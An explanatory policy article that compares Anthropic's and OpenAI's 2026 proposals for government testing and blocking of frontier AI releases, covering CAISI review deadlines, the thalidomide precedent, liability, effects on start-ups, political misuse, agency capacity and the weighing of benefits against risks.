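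Anthropic's June plan would let the government block a release over only four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. In November, Amodei also proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a much more capable model to improve its successors. An agency could extend the wait, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

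Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would have to evaluate a model before release, but the developer could launch it regardless of the result. The developer could also launch it if CAISI missed a deadline. Khan concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's ability to keep up with every release.

Suppose CAISI has one team that needs 20 days to test each model, and the deadline is 30 days. If two companies submit models on the same day, the team finishes the first on day 20 and the second on day 40. The second company can launch on day 30, when the team is halfway through testing its model. Without a deadline, the company would have to wait ten more days. A deadline therefore spares developers the delay caused by a slow agency, but exposes the public to the risk of models the agency hasn't finished testing.

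American drug law once had a similar deadline. Under a 1938 act, a company could sell a new drug if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object within a set period, normally 60 days. When a company applied to sell thalidomide in 1960, the reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the clock. Doctors abroad discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects before she had to approve or reject it. Congress abolished automatic approval in 1962. Even under the earlier law, Kelsey could refuse an application, a power CAISI would not have under OpenAI's plan.

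A test can matter even if the tester can't block a release. OpenAI's plan would preserve some liability for severe harm, so a company that ignored a bad result might later have to explain that choice to a jury. Khan warns that the plan states this liability only as a general principle. A lawsuit would also come too late to prevent a catastrophe.

Amodei wants companies to remain liable even if governments can block releases. In his November essay, quoted in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he writes that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from lawsuits. Under that rule, government clearance would not replace the company's own misuse and legal assessments.

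### Would testing protect the largest companies?

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that Amodei's June plan would bring new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to secure its own dominance. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reported that critics of his later proposals raised a similar concern about competition. A fixed review cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. A $10 million review would take 2% at a company with $500 million in annual revenue, but only about 0.015% at Anthropic, based on its third-quarter rate.

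In reply, Anthropic proposes exempting most companies, so a typical start-up would be free to release its models. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* explains that the rules would cover only developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

But the exemption could cover a small company with a dangerous model. Anthropic expects such models to need less computing power over time and wants to move to thresholds based on capability, which would bring some small companies back under the rules. The government could spare them the cost by paying for the tests. Khan notes that OpenAI's plan doesn't specify who would pay or where the threshold would be, although OpenAI promises to avoid unnecessary barriers for start-ups.

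### Could a government misuse the power?

A government could threaten to block a model because it dislikes the model's answers. *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* raises this concern about the June interventions and suggests that an increasingly authoritarian government may be tempted to shape how models describe the world. Published accounts of the Fable and GPT-5.6 cases refer to security and don't show a political motive. But such a motive is hard to rule out when a government approves customers by name and doesn't publish its standard.

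Amodei proposes allowing governments to block a release only for the four dangers, and requiring a clear administrative process. An official who disliked a model's politics would then have to invent a cyber or biological danger to block it, and a court could ask for the evidence. This protection would be weaker if the evidence were secret, as it often is in national security cases.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, doubts that any process can avoid contested judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He still supports giving governments the power to block a release, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work in the public interest. The government stopped a model in the Fable case without a dedicated law, which is another reason to pass one. Without such a law, officials would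 still have a blunter power, with fewer checks on its use.

### Can an agency do the work?

The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) warns that frontier AI is exposing the limits of current testing. According to Khan, there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI's contribution to its own improvement, although both are central to OpenAI's plan. If Congress overrode state laws before CAISI had built its tests, developers might for a time face neither the laws nor the tests.

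Staffing is easier to fix than the science. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers, so a fairly small specialist government agency could examine all their major models. She thinks this could be faster and more independent than building a private auditing industry. Developers can also help. Anthropic has offered computing and technical staff for government tests, but officials who rely too heavily on that support could repeat the company's mistakes.

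Giving an agency the power to block a release would not improve weak tests. thezvi points out that the major developers already test their models, and doubts that mandatory tests would have any "teeth". Until the tests improve, the agency could require a restricted release when results are unclear, instead of choosing between full approval and a ban.

### Who would weigh the benefits?

Suppose two models each carry a 0.5% chance of a severe cyberattack. One helps hospitals find flaws in their software, and the other writes better advertisements. An agency that judges only severe risks would treat them the same.

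Under the rules Amodei listed in June, the government would judge whether a risk is unacceptable, but nobody would be assigned to estimate what the public would lose if a model were blocked. He concedes in the same essay that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated economic trade-offs. Agency staff would also have more reason to block a model than to clear it, because the public would blame them if a model they cleared caused a disaster. Few people would notice the flaws in hospital systems that a blocked model might have found.

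Amodei compares frontier AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, but American regulators consider benefits differently when they approve aircraft and drugs. The Federal Aviation Administration checks an aircraft against safety standards without assessing whether it is needed. The FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its risks, so it can approve a toxic drug for cancer that it would reject for headaches. The aviation approach suits AI when developers can meet a standard that already reflects a sensible trade-off between benefits and risks, while the drug approach suits a model that falls short of the standard but could bring unusually large benefits.

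An agency could combine the two by enforcing minimum standards and allowing exceptions for particular users. To get an exception, a developer would have to show who would benefit, and officials from the relevant field, such as health or cybersecurity, would assess that claim separately from the risk. The Commerce Department made something like an exception on 26 June, when it restored access to Mythos 5 for selected American organisations before the public regained access to Fable 5. It may have weighed the benefits to defenders, or it may have trusted users it knew. If the department had published its reasons, the next applicant would know which it was and have an idea of what evidence to bring.
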